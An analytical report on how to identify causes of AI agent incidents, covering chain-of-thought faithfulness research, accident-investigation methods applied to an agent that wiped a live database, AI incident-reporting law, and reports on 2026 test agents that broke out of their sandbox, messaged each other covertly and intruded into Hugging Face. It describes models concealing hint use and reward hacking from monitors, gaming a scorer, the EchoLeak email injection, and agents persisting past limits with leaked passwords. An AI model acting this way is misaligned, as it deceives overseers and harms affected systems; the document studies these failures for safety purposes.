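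DeepSeek-R1 was in both studies, and its rate in the second was 74.8%. Young's hints were more explicit, the judge probably counted more responses as acknowledgements, and the model may have changed between the studies. The higher figures therefore don't prove that models have become more open about their reasons.

The result also depends on the counting method. Young used two. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged every case by asking whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The other accepted any chain of thought containing telltale words such as "professor said" and had three other models vote on the rest.

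| What the hint told the model | Acknowledged, by keywords and a vote | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Data tags attached to the question give this answer | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without authorization | 88.4% | 79.4% |

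The gap for the professor hint is large, probably because many chains of thought mention the professor's opinion and then give other reasons for the answer. An explanation can therefore mention a hint without telling the reader that it affected the answer.

### Hints that arrive through tools

Much of what influences a coding agent is in files and command outputs, not in the engineer's message. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested whether the location matters. They gave 15 models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.6, information about a user's preferences, such as whether the user was liberal or conservative. This information appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. In each place, it was either summarised plainly or left for the model to infer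 from raw material such as emails.

The researchers took the answers that followed the preference and counted how often the chain of thought recorded a decision to tailor them. All 15 models recorded this decision less often when the information came through a tool rather than in a message, and less often when they had to infer it. The difference between message and tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Eleven of the models also took a separate reading test, and each identified the preference correctly more than 80% of the time, so they could evidently read the material.

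A low rate of recording matters more if a model follows preferences often. Gema and colleagues combine the two:

silent following = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those that record it).

If half of the answers follow the preference and 60% of those record the decision, 20% of all answers follow the preference without recording it. In the experiment, between 43% and 58% of answers followed the preference, depending on how the model received it. Each question had two sides, so some answers may have matched the user's side by chance. The researchers reduced this problem by keeping only cases where the model took no firm position without the information.

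They also asked another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, to identify which answers had followed a preference. Access to the chain of thought detectably helped it only when the preference had been in the user's message. An investigator who relies on an agent's reasoning may therefore miss influences that were not in the prompt.

### Whether the model had access to the cause

A model may leave a cause out of its explanation because it had no access to that cause. It may also have selected among causes as human writers do, or training may have steered it towards reasons people find acceptable.

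People sometimes don't know the reasons for their own choices. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts experiments, described by Nisbett and Wilson in 1977, in which participants confidently gave reasons that were demonstrably not the causes of their choices. Claude's account of how it adds numbers looks similar, though the mistakes may have different origins. Researchers can also alter a model's internal state far more precisely than a person's.

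The evidence on whether models can access their own states is mixed. Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and it predicted that behaviour better than other models did. But when Song and colleagues asked models whether sentences were grammatical, a model's answers matched its own internal probabilities no better than other models' answers did.

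Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether models have access to their internal states by changing those states. He recorded a model's activity while it processed text in capital letters, subtracted its activity on ordinary text, and added the difference to the model while it was doing something else. He then asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and correctly named the injected concept about 20% of the time when he injected it at the right strength and in the right layer of the network. They did so before the concept had affected any words from which they could have inferred it.

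Lindsey requires a model's report about its own state to be accurate and grounded, meaning that a different state would have led to a different report. A model's statement that it is a language model is accurate, but the model may only be repeating what training taught it to say. The models may also have made up the other details they gave about the injected thoughts, such as that they felt intense. The setting is also artificial, and it is much easier to check whether a model noticed a foreign concept than whether it correctly reported why it made a decision.

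Some work studies self-reports that come closer to giving reasons for decisions. *Don't Ask* (2026) cites a finding by Plunkett and colleagues that models with extra training can report how heavily they weigh different attributes when they choose. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) adds a test of whether such reports are grounded, meaning that the report and the behaviour share a cause inside the model. The test is useful because a model might have learned the behaviour and a correct description of it separately, and would then keep giving the same plausible description even if the behaviour changed.

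### Selecting as people do

Models learn from human writing, so they might have learned to leave causes out as people do. Kunz and Kuhlmann examined GPT-4's responses to 200 instructions. At least two of three raters found an explanation in 137 of the responses. Of these, 79 were selective according to the paper's table, but 61 according to its text. Selection was common by either count, especially in answers about factual matters like nutrition and climate.

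This evidence is weaker than it seems. The raters judged whether an explanation listed contributing factors, which doesn't establish that it left any out. Most of the explanations were also about the world rather than how GPT-4 had reached its answer. They show that models explain things selectively, and models might do the same when they explain themselves.

Young's results may also reflect human-like selection. The models most often acknowledged the grader and the stolen answer key, both of which involve breaking a rule. People likewise favour the professor who took a pen against the rules. Young also cites a study in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. In Young's results, however, the hint about the stolen key explicitly told the models to use the information, so its wording may partly explain why they acknowledged it so often.

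In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that a chain of thought that omits the hint is often incomplete rather than unfaithful. They sampled many answers to the same question and estimated the chance that at least one of k chains of thought would mention the hint. When the hint was the professor's opinion, that chance reached nearly 90% for one small model with 16 chains of thought. The smaller models' chains of thought hardly ever mentioned hints in data tags or visual marks, however many were sampled.

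The 90% needs careful reading. If each attempt independently has a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, then

1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89,

so a model can score that well while leaving the hint out 87% of the time. Repeated sampling can show that a model is able to mention a hint, but a user normally sees one attempt. The software that checked for mentions was also poor, and found only 31% of them.

Their other experiment is more persuasive. They took reasoning that a model had written after seeing a hint, but that didn't mention it, and gave it back to the model with the original question and no hint. They then calculated

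indirect effect = P(hinted answer, given that reasoning) − P(hinted answer, given reasoning written without a hint).

For the professor's hint, this was above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. The hint changed the reasoning, which then changed the answer. The written reasoning was therefore a real cause of the answer, although it didn't show the hint's influence. Readers need to know about the professor if they want to know whether the model will defer to the next one, but they may not if they only want to check the argument.

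### Training towards acceptable reasons

A model's final answer often omits what its chain of thought contains. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. The model acknowledged the hint only in its chain of thought in 55.4% of these cases, only in its final answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%. In Young's keyword count, GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93% of its chains of thought and in none of its final answers.

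The model had already written about the hint, so lack of access is a poor explanation for these omissions. It may have chosen reasons to suit its reader, since somebody who asks a chemistry question expects a chemical reason. Or training may have discouraged it from citing a stolen answer key by giving such answers low scores. Kunz and Kuhlmann similarly suggest that GPT-4's explanations rarely gave subjective reasons because its developers had probably penalised bias in training.

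More direct evidence comes from reward hacking, in which a model gains a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. According to Young, when Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning that rewarded following hints, the models used the hints more but acknowledged this less than 2% of the time. This shows that training can spread a shortcut without making models admit to it, but not that training taught them to hide it. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) summarises a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues that supports the stronger claim. Training a model against a monitor that read its reasoning led it to conceal its reward hacking.

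To separate the three explanations, an investigator could start by asking the model whether the hint changed its answer. The investigator also needs to ask this in cases where the hint changed nothing, because a model that says yes equally often in both is guessing from the prompt. If the model's answers track the hint's effect, it had access to that effect, and the investigator can next tell it that the reader wants to know every influence. A model that left out the hint because it was selecting causes for a reader should then mention it. If the model still omits the hint, the investigator would want to compare versions of the model from before and after the training that scored its explanations.

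Gema and colleagues tried something like the change of reader by telling models to attribute relevant information to its source. This narrowed the gap in openness between user messages and tools in seven of the 15 models, but partly because some of the seven became less open about the user's message. Telling models that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably help either.

An outright denial is harder to excuse as selection than an omission is. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites reasoning models that used a hint in a question but said they saw none, which is false whatever caused them to say it.

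One could also train models to name hints. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) rewrites chains of thought to state whether a cue changed the answer, then trains models on the rewritten versions. Models trained this way may learn to mention planted hints but leave out the influences that matter in practice, a danger Zaman and Srivastava raise about similar methods.

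### When a task requires written reasoning

Defenders of chain of thought have a good reply to the hint experiments. A multiple-choice question is easy enough for a model to answer without writing anything, so the text may play no part in producing the answer. Korbak and colleagues argued in 2025 that complex problems often require a model to write out its reasoning. In those cases, the text should contain the steps that the answer depends on.

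Researchers can test this by removing the steps. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) counts a step as necessary if the answer changes without it. Three models, including Claude Opus, mostly did not need their written steps to answer simple questions. On film reviews that combined praise and criticism, 28% to 35% of these models' steps were necessary. For a fourth model, MiniMax-M2.5, at least 66% were necessary on every task. The reply therefore holds for some models and tasks, and an investigator has to check whether it holds for the model and task under investigation.

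Models can also do some of their reasoning without writing it in readable text. Baherwani and colleagues gave 13 models meaningless filler, such as a fixed list of animals, between a question and its answer. The filler made many of the models more accurate, by up to 13 percentage points, though it helped less than ordinary written reasoning. The tasks were simple arithmetic and counting, so the result doesn't show that a model could plan a long project this way.

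A shortcut can make a difficult task easy, which is a bigger problem for the reply. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) compared reasoning on 100 questions with and without a cue that suggested an answer. The cue sharply reduced the number of steps that affected the answer, even when the model would have chosen that answer anyway. In the five cases where the model did not follow the cue, the number of such steps hardly changed. So the written reasoning may be least informative when the model has reached its answer another way, which is when an investigator most needs it.

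Even when a model needs written reasoning to do a task, that reasoning contains only what the task requires. The company's agent had to work out which database it had reached in order to clear the right one, and it wrote down its mistaken conclusion. An investigator can test how much that sentence mattered by correcting it and letting the agent continue. But the agent didn't have to work anything out to guess instead of asking the engineer. Training had already made it more likely to guess, and it could do so without writing down why it didn't ask.

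## Where accident investigations stop, and what AI incident reports ask for

An investigator who reads the agent's chain of thought will soon find the sentence where the agent mistook the live database for the test copy. The investigator could easily stop there, since the mistake came just before the deletion and anyone can understand it. To go further back, the investigator would have to find out how the developer trained the model. Safety researchers have studied how investigators choose where to stop, and lawmakers have begun to decide what reports on AI incidents must contain.

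### Stop rules

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen argued in *Event analysis and the problem of causality* that finding the causes of an accident afterwards depends on a pragmatic stop rule. A stop rule is the principle, stated or not, by which an investigator stops looking for earlier causes. According to Rasmussen, investigators commonly stop when they reach a familiar kind of cause, when they reach one with a known remedy, or when the evidence runs out.

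These rules can produce three different root causes for the lost orders. Someone who has read many accident reports will recognise a careless instruction and stop there. A network administrator will stop at the credentials, because administrators know how to narrow permissions. An investigator who wants to know why the agent guessed will ask the developer for the agent's training records, and will have to stop if the developer refuses.

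Familiarity is the worst of these reasons, because a cause can be familiar without having made much difference to the event. In *The Need to Understand Why Things Go Wrong*, the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel quotes Nietzsche's remark that people find it comforting to trace the unknown back to the familiar. Hollnagel thinks accident investigators have the same weakness.

A known remedy is a better reason to stop, at least when the aim is prevention, but stopping there leaves out faults that nobody yet knows how to correct. *What you find is not always what you fix* (Lundberg, 2010) reports interviews with 22 Swedish accident investigators. Many investigations ended at "preventable causes", which already had a remedy. If every inquiry into a coding agent stopped at permissions, nobody would collect the evidence that might persuade developers to look for a better way to score their models.

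Every investigation eventually runs out of evidence, but that doesn't make the last known factor the root cause. A report can state that the developer did not share its training records, so the investigation ended at the agent's decision to guess.

Rasmussen also suggested that accident reports so often name the operator because it is hard to trace causes back "through" a person, when nobody can be sure why she acted as she did. It is similarly hard with a language model, since the model's own account may leave out what influenced it. But investigators can run a model again under changed conditions, which they can't do with a pilot, so they have less excuse for stopping at "the agent made a mistake".

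### Three methods applied to the lost orders

The simplest method of root cause analysis is to ask "why?" about five times, a practice that Toyota made famous in its factories. For the lost orders, the answers might be:

1. The orders vanished because the agent emptied the live database.
2. It did so because it took the live database for the test copy.
3. It made this mistake because the instruction did not name the environment.
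4. The engineer didn't name it because she assumed there was only one database the agent could reach.
5. She assumed this because nobody had trained her to use the agent.

The company would conclude that it should train its engineers. But if the second question had been why the agent *could* empty the live database, the answers would have led to the credentials, then to the copied settings file, and then to the administrator who was short of time. Both chains of answers are true. If every answer had four joint causes, five rounds of questions could end in 4⁵ = 1,024 different places, and the method has no rule for choosing among them.

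The method works better in a factory. Ladkin (2012), in *Root Cause Analysis*, gives quality control as one of the two main reasons for looking for root causes. In his example, a manufacturer wants to raise the share of a production line's items that pass inspection from 80% to 99.9%. The manufacturer can change a suspected cause and see whether the pass rate rises, so it soon finds out if it was wrong. After an accident, investigators often have no such test. A coding agent is more like the production line, because the company can repeat the task a hundred times on a copy of its system.

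The British psychologist James Reason pictured an organisation's defences as layers with holes. An accident happens when the holes line up. He distinguished active failures, which people commit just before the accident, from latent conditions, which designers and managers create earlier and which may do no harm for years. In the database case, the vague instruction and the agent's mistake are active failures. The broad credentials, the missing confirmation step and the training are latent conditions. Investigators using Reason's model would also ask which other defences the company could have had, such as a recent backup.

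Picturing defences as separate layers can make an accident seem less likely than it is. Suppose three defences each fail in 10% of runs. If they fail independently, all three fail in 0.1³ = 0.1% of runs. But the administrator's lack of time might explain both the broad credentials and the missing confirmation step. If those two defences always fail together, and the third still fails independently, all three fail in 0.1² = 1% of runs.

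Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, criticises methods that represent accidents as chains of events. In *Engineering a Safer World*, she argues that investigators choose the events and their connecting conditions subjectively, and tend to discount system-wide factors. Her method treats an accident as a failure of control. Investigators first write down a safety constraint, such as "no program deletes live orders without approval". They then diagram the people and systems that should have enforced it, and ask what each one could do, what information it received, and whether its picture of the situation was correct.

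At the bottom of this structure, the agent controlled the database but was mistaken about it. The engineer controlled the agent, but she received no message showing which database it had reached. The company's managers controlled permissions but never checked them. The developer controlled the training but may never have learned that its customers gave agents live credentials, in which case it had little reason to discourage guessing.

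| Factor | Five whys, first chain | Reason's layers | Leveson's control structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague instruction | yes | active failure | yes |
| Agent's mistake about the database | yes | active failure | yes |
| Broad credentials | no | latent condition | yes |
| No confirmation step | no | latent condition | yes, as missing feedback and control |
| Training that rewarded finishing | no | latent condition | yes |
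| Developer not told how customers use the agent | no | easy to miss | yes |

Leveson's method finds the most factors here, but it also takes the most work, and the company can't see much of the structure. The longer list isn't necessarily more accurate. An investigator still has to show that knowing about the credentials would have led the developer to train the agent differently.

Hollnagel and Speziali (2008), in *Study on Developments in Accident Investigation Methods*, compared methods for the Swedish nuclear regulator at a time when the country's nuclear industry had used a single method since the 1990s. They suggested choosing a method based on how tightly a system's parts depend on one another and how fully anybody can describe the system. By this standard, the five whys method is a poor choice for an agent whose behaviour nobody can fully describe, though it may be enough for a jammed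 conveyor belt.

Most investigators use the method in their organisation's manual. *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel, 2009) examined eight investigation manuals for their assumptions about how accidents happen, the factors they covered and the activities that made up an investigation. All eight used complex linear models, the family that includes Reason's layers, in which an accident results from a combination of failures and weakened defences. The manuals generally covered human, technical, organisational and information factors. The causes that investigators found reflected these assumptions, and typically became the specific problems that the organisation then tried to fix.

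The study covers what manuals contain, and experienced investigators may well look beyond them. But if an AI company's incident form lists "user error", "model error" and "infrastructure" as the options, the company will probably sort its incidents into those groups and learn little about failures that arise from interactions between the three.

### The dispute over root causes

In *The Field Guide*, a handbook on investigating human error, Dekker (2017) argues that accidents have no root or primary cause because they result from multiple factors. He also criticises the "bad apple theory", the view that a system would be safe but for a few unreliable people.

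The database case supports him. Removing any of the four factors would have prevented the deletion, so the usual test for a root cause, that removing it would prevent recurrence, doesn't select one of them. In some incidents, no single component is even faulty. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) describe a possible example in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*. After OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model in April 2025, it found that the model had become excessively flattering. OpenAI thought that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, might have caused this in combination. If so, an investigator who insists on one root cause will have to pick one of these changes, even though none was harmful by itself.

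Investigators can also stop too early by naming a broken rule as the single cause. If the company's handbook told engineers to name the environment, this engineer broke the rule, but engineers may have ignored it on hundreds of days when nothing went wrong. The violation alone therefore doesn't explain why the orders vanished on this one. A safety bulletin from IChemE, the Institution of Chemical Engineers, points out that work as people do it always differs from work as the rules describe it. Workers have even used strict obedience to every rule as industrial action, because it slows production so much.

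Companies need to prioritize repairs, but they can do this without ranking causes. Defenders of root cause analysis can raise a serious objection to unranked lists: a company with two administrators can't act on fifteen contributing factors, and a manager who receives such a list may choose whatever is cheapest. But the company can narrow the credentials first because this takes an hour and protects against many different mistakes. It doesn't have to claim that the credentials caused more of the deletion than the instruction did.

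### Probable cause, contributing factors and liability

Air-accident investigators have spent decades working out how to name causes without deciding who is liable. Under Annex 13, the international standard set by the International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, in an annex to its founding convention, investigators aim only to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. Annex 13 defines causes as the actions, omissions, events or conditions that led to the accident, and contributing factors as those whose absence would have made it less likely or less severe. Naming either does not imply that anybody was at fault.

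These definitions overlap. The orders could not have been lost without live credentials, so the credentials could count as a cause or as a contributing factor. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau avoids the choice by using only "contributing factor". Its definition includes factors without which another contributing factor would probably not have existed, which resembles Lewis's chains of dependence.

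The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents and some road crashes, does choose among causes. Its reports state a probable cause, followed by contributing factors. In 2019 it reported on a 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian. The board gave the probable cause as the safety operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. The contributing factors included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to guard against automation complacency, people's tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. The board also named the pedestrian's crossing away from a crosswalk and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

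The board found that the software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her correctly. It included this in neither the probable cause nor the contributing factors. The omission is defensible, since the car was a prototype with an operator on board because such failures were likely. The software's mistake was therefore an expected background condition, like the oxygen in an ordinary house fire. But a developer of self-driving cars who read only the board's conclusion would miss a cause that it could correct.

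US law bars lawyers from using the board's reports in civil suits for damages, although courts may admit the investigators' factual records. This protection helps because people will tell investigators more if the report can't be used against them in such a suit. It doesn't stop readers from treating "probable cause" as a verdict, and it doesn't settle who is liable. The board could list Uber's failures even though prosecutors had already decided that the company was not criminally liable for the pedestrian's death.

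### Sorting the causes of agent incidents

Ezell and colleagues adapted methods from aviation and other safety-critical fields to AI agents. They sort causes into three groups. System factors come from how developers build the agent, including its training data, learning methods, standing instructions and scaffolding (the code that connects the model to its tools). Contextual factors come from a particular use, including the task, the tools and the information the agent receives. Cognitive errors are observable failures in the agent's behaviour, which they divide into errors of observation, understanding, decision-making and action. They don't assume that agents think as people do.

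| Group | Factors in the lost orders | Information an investigator needs |
|---|---|---|
| System | Training that rewarded finishing tasks | Training documents and a log of changes between versions |
| Contextual | Vague instruction; broad credentials | The engineer's prompt; records of how the agent got access to each tool |
| Cognitive | Concluding without enough evidence that this was the test copy | Reasoning text, actions and outputs |

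The missing confirmation step could be a system factor, if the developer's scaffolding should have asked for approval, or a contextual one, if the company should have set this up. Ezell and colleagues accept such overlaps and advise investigators to use whichever group best helps them find a correction. The groups also make it harder to stop at the agent's mistake. Cognitive errors are closest to the incident, but in this framework they arise from system and contextual factors, which investigators still have to look for.

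The framework gives investigators hypotheses to test but doesn't rank them. It is most useful for linking each hypothesis to the evidence needed to test it. For example, user prompts help identify contextual factors. Reasoning text is relevant to all three groups, though it may not match the process that produced the action. For some tests, investigators must recreate the incident, which also requires the exact model version, its settings and access to the system.

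Ezell and colleagues would put only part of this in the report, such as the model version, a description of the tools, and logs with private details removed. Developers would keep the rest for investigators who ask. But under the 2025 policy they cite, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for only 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI let approved customers arrange for no data to be kept. If an investigation begins on the 31st day, the third stop rule may apply from the start. Longer retention would help but would also expose more private data to theft, and Ezell and colleagues suggest reserving it for riskier uses, such as agents that handle people's money.

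Their example is EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to users' emails and files. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the problem, but the public accounts don't establish whether Copilot failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from the user's request or recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. Labelling text that comes from outside might help with the first failure but would do little about the second. Without the reasoning text and the logs, outsiders can't judge whether Microsoft's fix addressed the cause.

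### What fixed categories record

Public incident databases draw on even less information. The AI Incident Database collects cases mostly from news articles, and the MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to sort those cases into fixed categories. The tracker's causal categories allow 27 combinations of entity (human, AI system or other), intent (intentional, unintentional or other) and timing (before deployment, after deployment or other).

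The lost orders would probably be recorded as "AI, unintentional, after deployment". So would a deletion caused by a network fault or by the agent misreading a clear instruction. The entry has no place for the credentials or the confirmation step. Even the entity is disputable, because a classifier that focused on the engineer's instruction could reasonably enter "human".

Ezell and colleagues describe a similar problem. A database could record the same harm and the same technical cause for two accidents involving the same self-driving vehicle, even though one arose from unexpected braking and the other from a misidentified stop sign. They also mention a Korean chatbot that made offensive remarks about minorities. The AI Incident Database attributed the remarks to "distributional bias", but with more evidence, investigators might have found out whether the instructions to the people who rated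 the chatbot's answers had caused the bias.

Broad categories are still useful for counting incidents and deciding where to investigate, though they can't replace an investigation. Researchers can use the tracker to see whether unintentional incidents are becoming a larger share of the total, which they could not do with a thousand narratives that each used different terms. They would have to allow for its reliance on news reports, because journalists tend to report unusual events, so common failures that no longer surprise anyone will be missing.

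### What three legal rules require

Regulators can demand evidence that isn't available to incident databases. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment or critical infrastructure. The provider, usually the developer, must report a serious incident as soon as it has established a causal link with the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. *Article 73*, as reproduced by activeMind.legal, sets a limit of 15 days after the provider or the deployer, the organisation using the system, becomes aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action.

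The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) applies a test of counterfactual dependence. An incident or malfunction is a cause if "the harm in its concrete form" would not, or probably would not, have occurred without it. The words "in its concrete form" mean that it still counts as a cause even if a back-up cause, such as the faulty clean-up script, would have destroyed the orders at a different time and in a different way.

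The link can also be indirect. If an AI system misreads a medical image and a doctor then chooses the wrong treatment, the system's error still counts. But the guidance excludes incidents that result from unexpected use or unexpected errors by users. A provider that considers a customer's instruction an unexpected error could therefore conclude that it has nothing to report.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the Act's rules defining high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for systems in products covered by other EU safety laws. It does not list Article 73 among the postponed provisions, but the article has little to apply to until those definitions take effect. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives the same two dates for the reporting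 duty and still lists the guidance as a draft.

Under a separate duty in Article 55, providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, must already report serious incidents. The final version of the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to comply and calls for both the chain of events and a root cause analysis. The analysis must describe the outputs that led to the incident and the factors that contributed to them, including the inputs and any failures of safety measures. The first report is due within 2 to 15 days, updates follow every four weeks, and the final report is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution (Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications*, 2025).

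This is the most detailed of the three rules, but on a strict reading, a developer could still leave out the missing confirmation step. In the structural model of the lost orders, the instruction, credentials and training led to the command. The missing step took effect only afterwards, so it did not contribute to the output. It also can't count as a safety measure that failed, because it never existed, and an absence is not naturally an item in a chain of events. A careful developer would include it anyway.

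According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the duties for these models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. Providers that don't sign the Code must still comply with the Act. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, so the Code also separates causes from liability. However, it doesn't offer the protection from lawsuits that US air-accident reports have.

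California's SB 53 has required developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents since 1 January 2026. The text that Counsel Stack publishes lists four items for the report: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short and plain statement describing it, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. The list doesn't include the incident's cause, but a developer can't always explain why an incident qualifies without making a causal claim. For example, the definition quoted in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) includes loss of control of a model "causing death or bodily injury". For an incident of this kind, the developer has to state that the loss of control caused the death or injury, but doesn't have to explain why control was lost.

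| Rule | What the report must contain about causes | In force |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | A causal link, or a likely one, between the system and the harm; the provider must also investigate | From December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system |
| General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Chain of events and root cause analysis | Duties under the Act since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026; signing is optional |
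| California's SB 53 | Nothing about what led to the incident, only why it qualifies | Since January 2026 |

### Who chooses the causes

Probably none of these rules would cover a small company's lost orders. Suppose instead that the agent had deleted a hospital's patient records, and a patient died because her doctors couldn't see that she was allergic to a drug. The hospital chose the agent's credentials, and the developer chose its training. Under all three rules, the developer would decide whether the event was reportable and then, to the extent the rule requires it, which causes to name. The developer has a clear interest in naming the credentials, and the hospital would have an equally clear interest in naming the training if anyone asked it.

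The arrangement makes practical sense because the developer has the training records and the model, and an outsider might take months to learn what the developer's engineers could find out in a day. The developer also has reason to want the truth, since the same fault could harm other customers. Its private analysis may therefore be thorough even if its report to the regulator isn't.

Authorities have some ways to challenge the developer's choice. Under Article 73, providers must tell the authorities before altering a system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. According to the draft guidance, such alterations include changing log files and overwriting training data. Regulation 2026/1744 also lets the EU's AI Office appoint independent experts and order companies to preserve data and explain the AI systems it supervises. But the Office's powers are for checking compliance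 with the law. An investigator who wants to know whether a developer broke a rule may stop after finding that it didn't, even if lawful training was one of the causes of the patient's death.

California lets members of the public report incidents too, so the hospital or the patient's family could give their own account. They would know about the allergy and the missing records, but not how the developer had scored the model's attempts at tasks. Confidentiality makes the two accounts harder to combine, because the people who could compare them may never see both.

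In a US air-accident investigation, the manufacturer contributes technical knowledge but the safety board determines the probable cause. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has proposed independent investigations for AI incidents too. Independent investigators would not share the developer's interest in the outcome, but they would still need a stop rule to decide how far back to trace the causes. They could trace them past the agent's mistake only if the developer had kept the evidence and let them use it.

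## Three reports on the 2026 Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts open-source models and datasets. The next month, OpenAI let outside investigators use its evidence. Three reports on the intrusion appeared on 26 August. OpenAI published two of them, a summary titled *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) wrote the third, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, about what they found during six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

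### What happened in July

On 7 July, OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can break into a program through a given weakness. OpenAI ran them without some of the safeguards it uses in its public products, because it wanted to measure what the models could do. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but some of them found a way to leave each other messages on an internal server that supplied software packages, and to reach the internet through it. Between 11 and 13 July, agents used leaked passwords and previously unknown software flaws to enter Hugging Face's production systems, where they obtained more passwords, private data and private code. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it with its own agents four days later. About 95% of the agents involved ran an internal research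 model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

Hugging Face had already published a technical timeline of the attack, and Wijk and colleagues took some technical details from it. Hugging Face could see what the agents did on its own machines, and it shut them out on 13 July. But the agents' instructions, reasoning and training were in OpenAI's records, so an explanation of why the agents attacked had to come from OpenAI or from someone it gave access to those records.

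### The causes each report names

In its summary, OpenAI lists four patterns of behaviour that contributed to the intrusion: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. It calls looking up solutions online "a primary driver" and the agents' reluctance to give up "another key driver". These terms don't rank the two, since there can be more than one primary driver.

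In the technical report, OpenAI gives a different short list of causes, describing a "rare and unexpected confluence of events" that consisted of impossible tasks, persistent models, and messages that drew agents away from their goals. The list omits reward hacking, although the report discusses it at length. OpenAI therefore selected slightly different causes from the same facts in two documents on the same day.

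| Factor | OpenAI, summary | OpenAI, technical report | Wijk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that may have been impossible | "a substantial contributor" | one of the three events | yes |
| Agents that rarely gave up | "another key driver" | one of the three events | yes, helped by large budgets |
| Looking up solutions | "a primary driver" | yes | a lesser motive |
| Learning how the scorer worked | a reason agents kept going | only attempts to trick it | the main motive |
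| Messages between agents | yes | one of the three events | yes |
| Training that rewarded similar behaviour | may have contributed | yes | outside the scope |
| Weak barriers around the test | yes | yes | described, not assessed |
| Safeguards switched off | yes | yes, with experiments | mentioned, not assessed |
| Earlier warnings | late May | late May and 27 June | outside the scope |

OpenAI's most striking evidence is about the impossible tasks. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and before the incident none of OpenAI's models had ever given a correct answer to 198 of them. These were 22% of the tasks in the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Task for task, an unsolved one was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up:

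(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47.

This helps explain which agents came to the message board, but it explains much less about which of the agents already there joined the attack, because nearly all of them did. Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, and found that over 90% quickly joined in.

An unsolved task is also not necessarily impossible. Wijk and colleagues cite ExploitGym's estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into through the intended weakness, which would be roughly 270 to 360 tasks. If the estimate is right, OpenAI's models gave correct answers to at least 70 tasks that had no intended solution. This could have happened because OpenAI's scorer checked only the answer, not how the agent got it.

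The evidence about training comes from OpenAI, which used AI monitors to search the reasoning text from millions of past runs. Probing of the surrounding computer systems and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication both became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a hidden software library. It found a way to copy the original, handed in the copy and received a high score, which made such behaviour more likely in future. In its summary, OpenAI says only that this reinforcement "may have contributed" to what the model did in July. The caution is reasonable, because the technical report describes no comparison with a model trained without those rewards.

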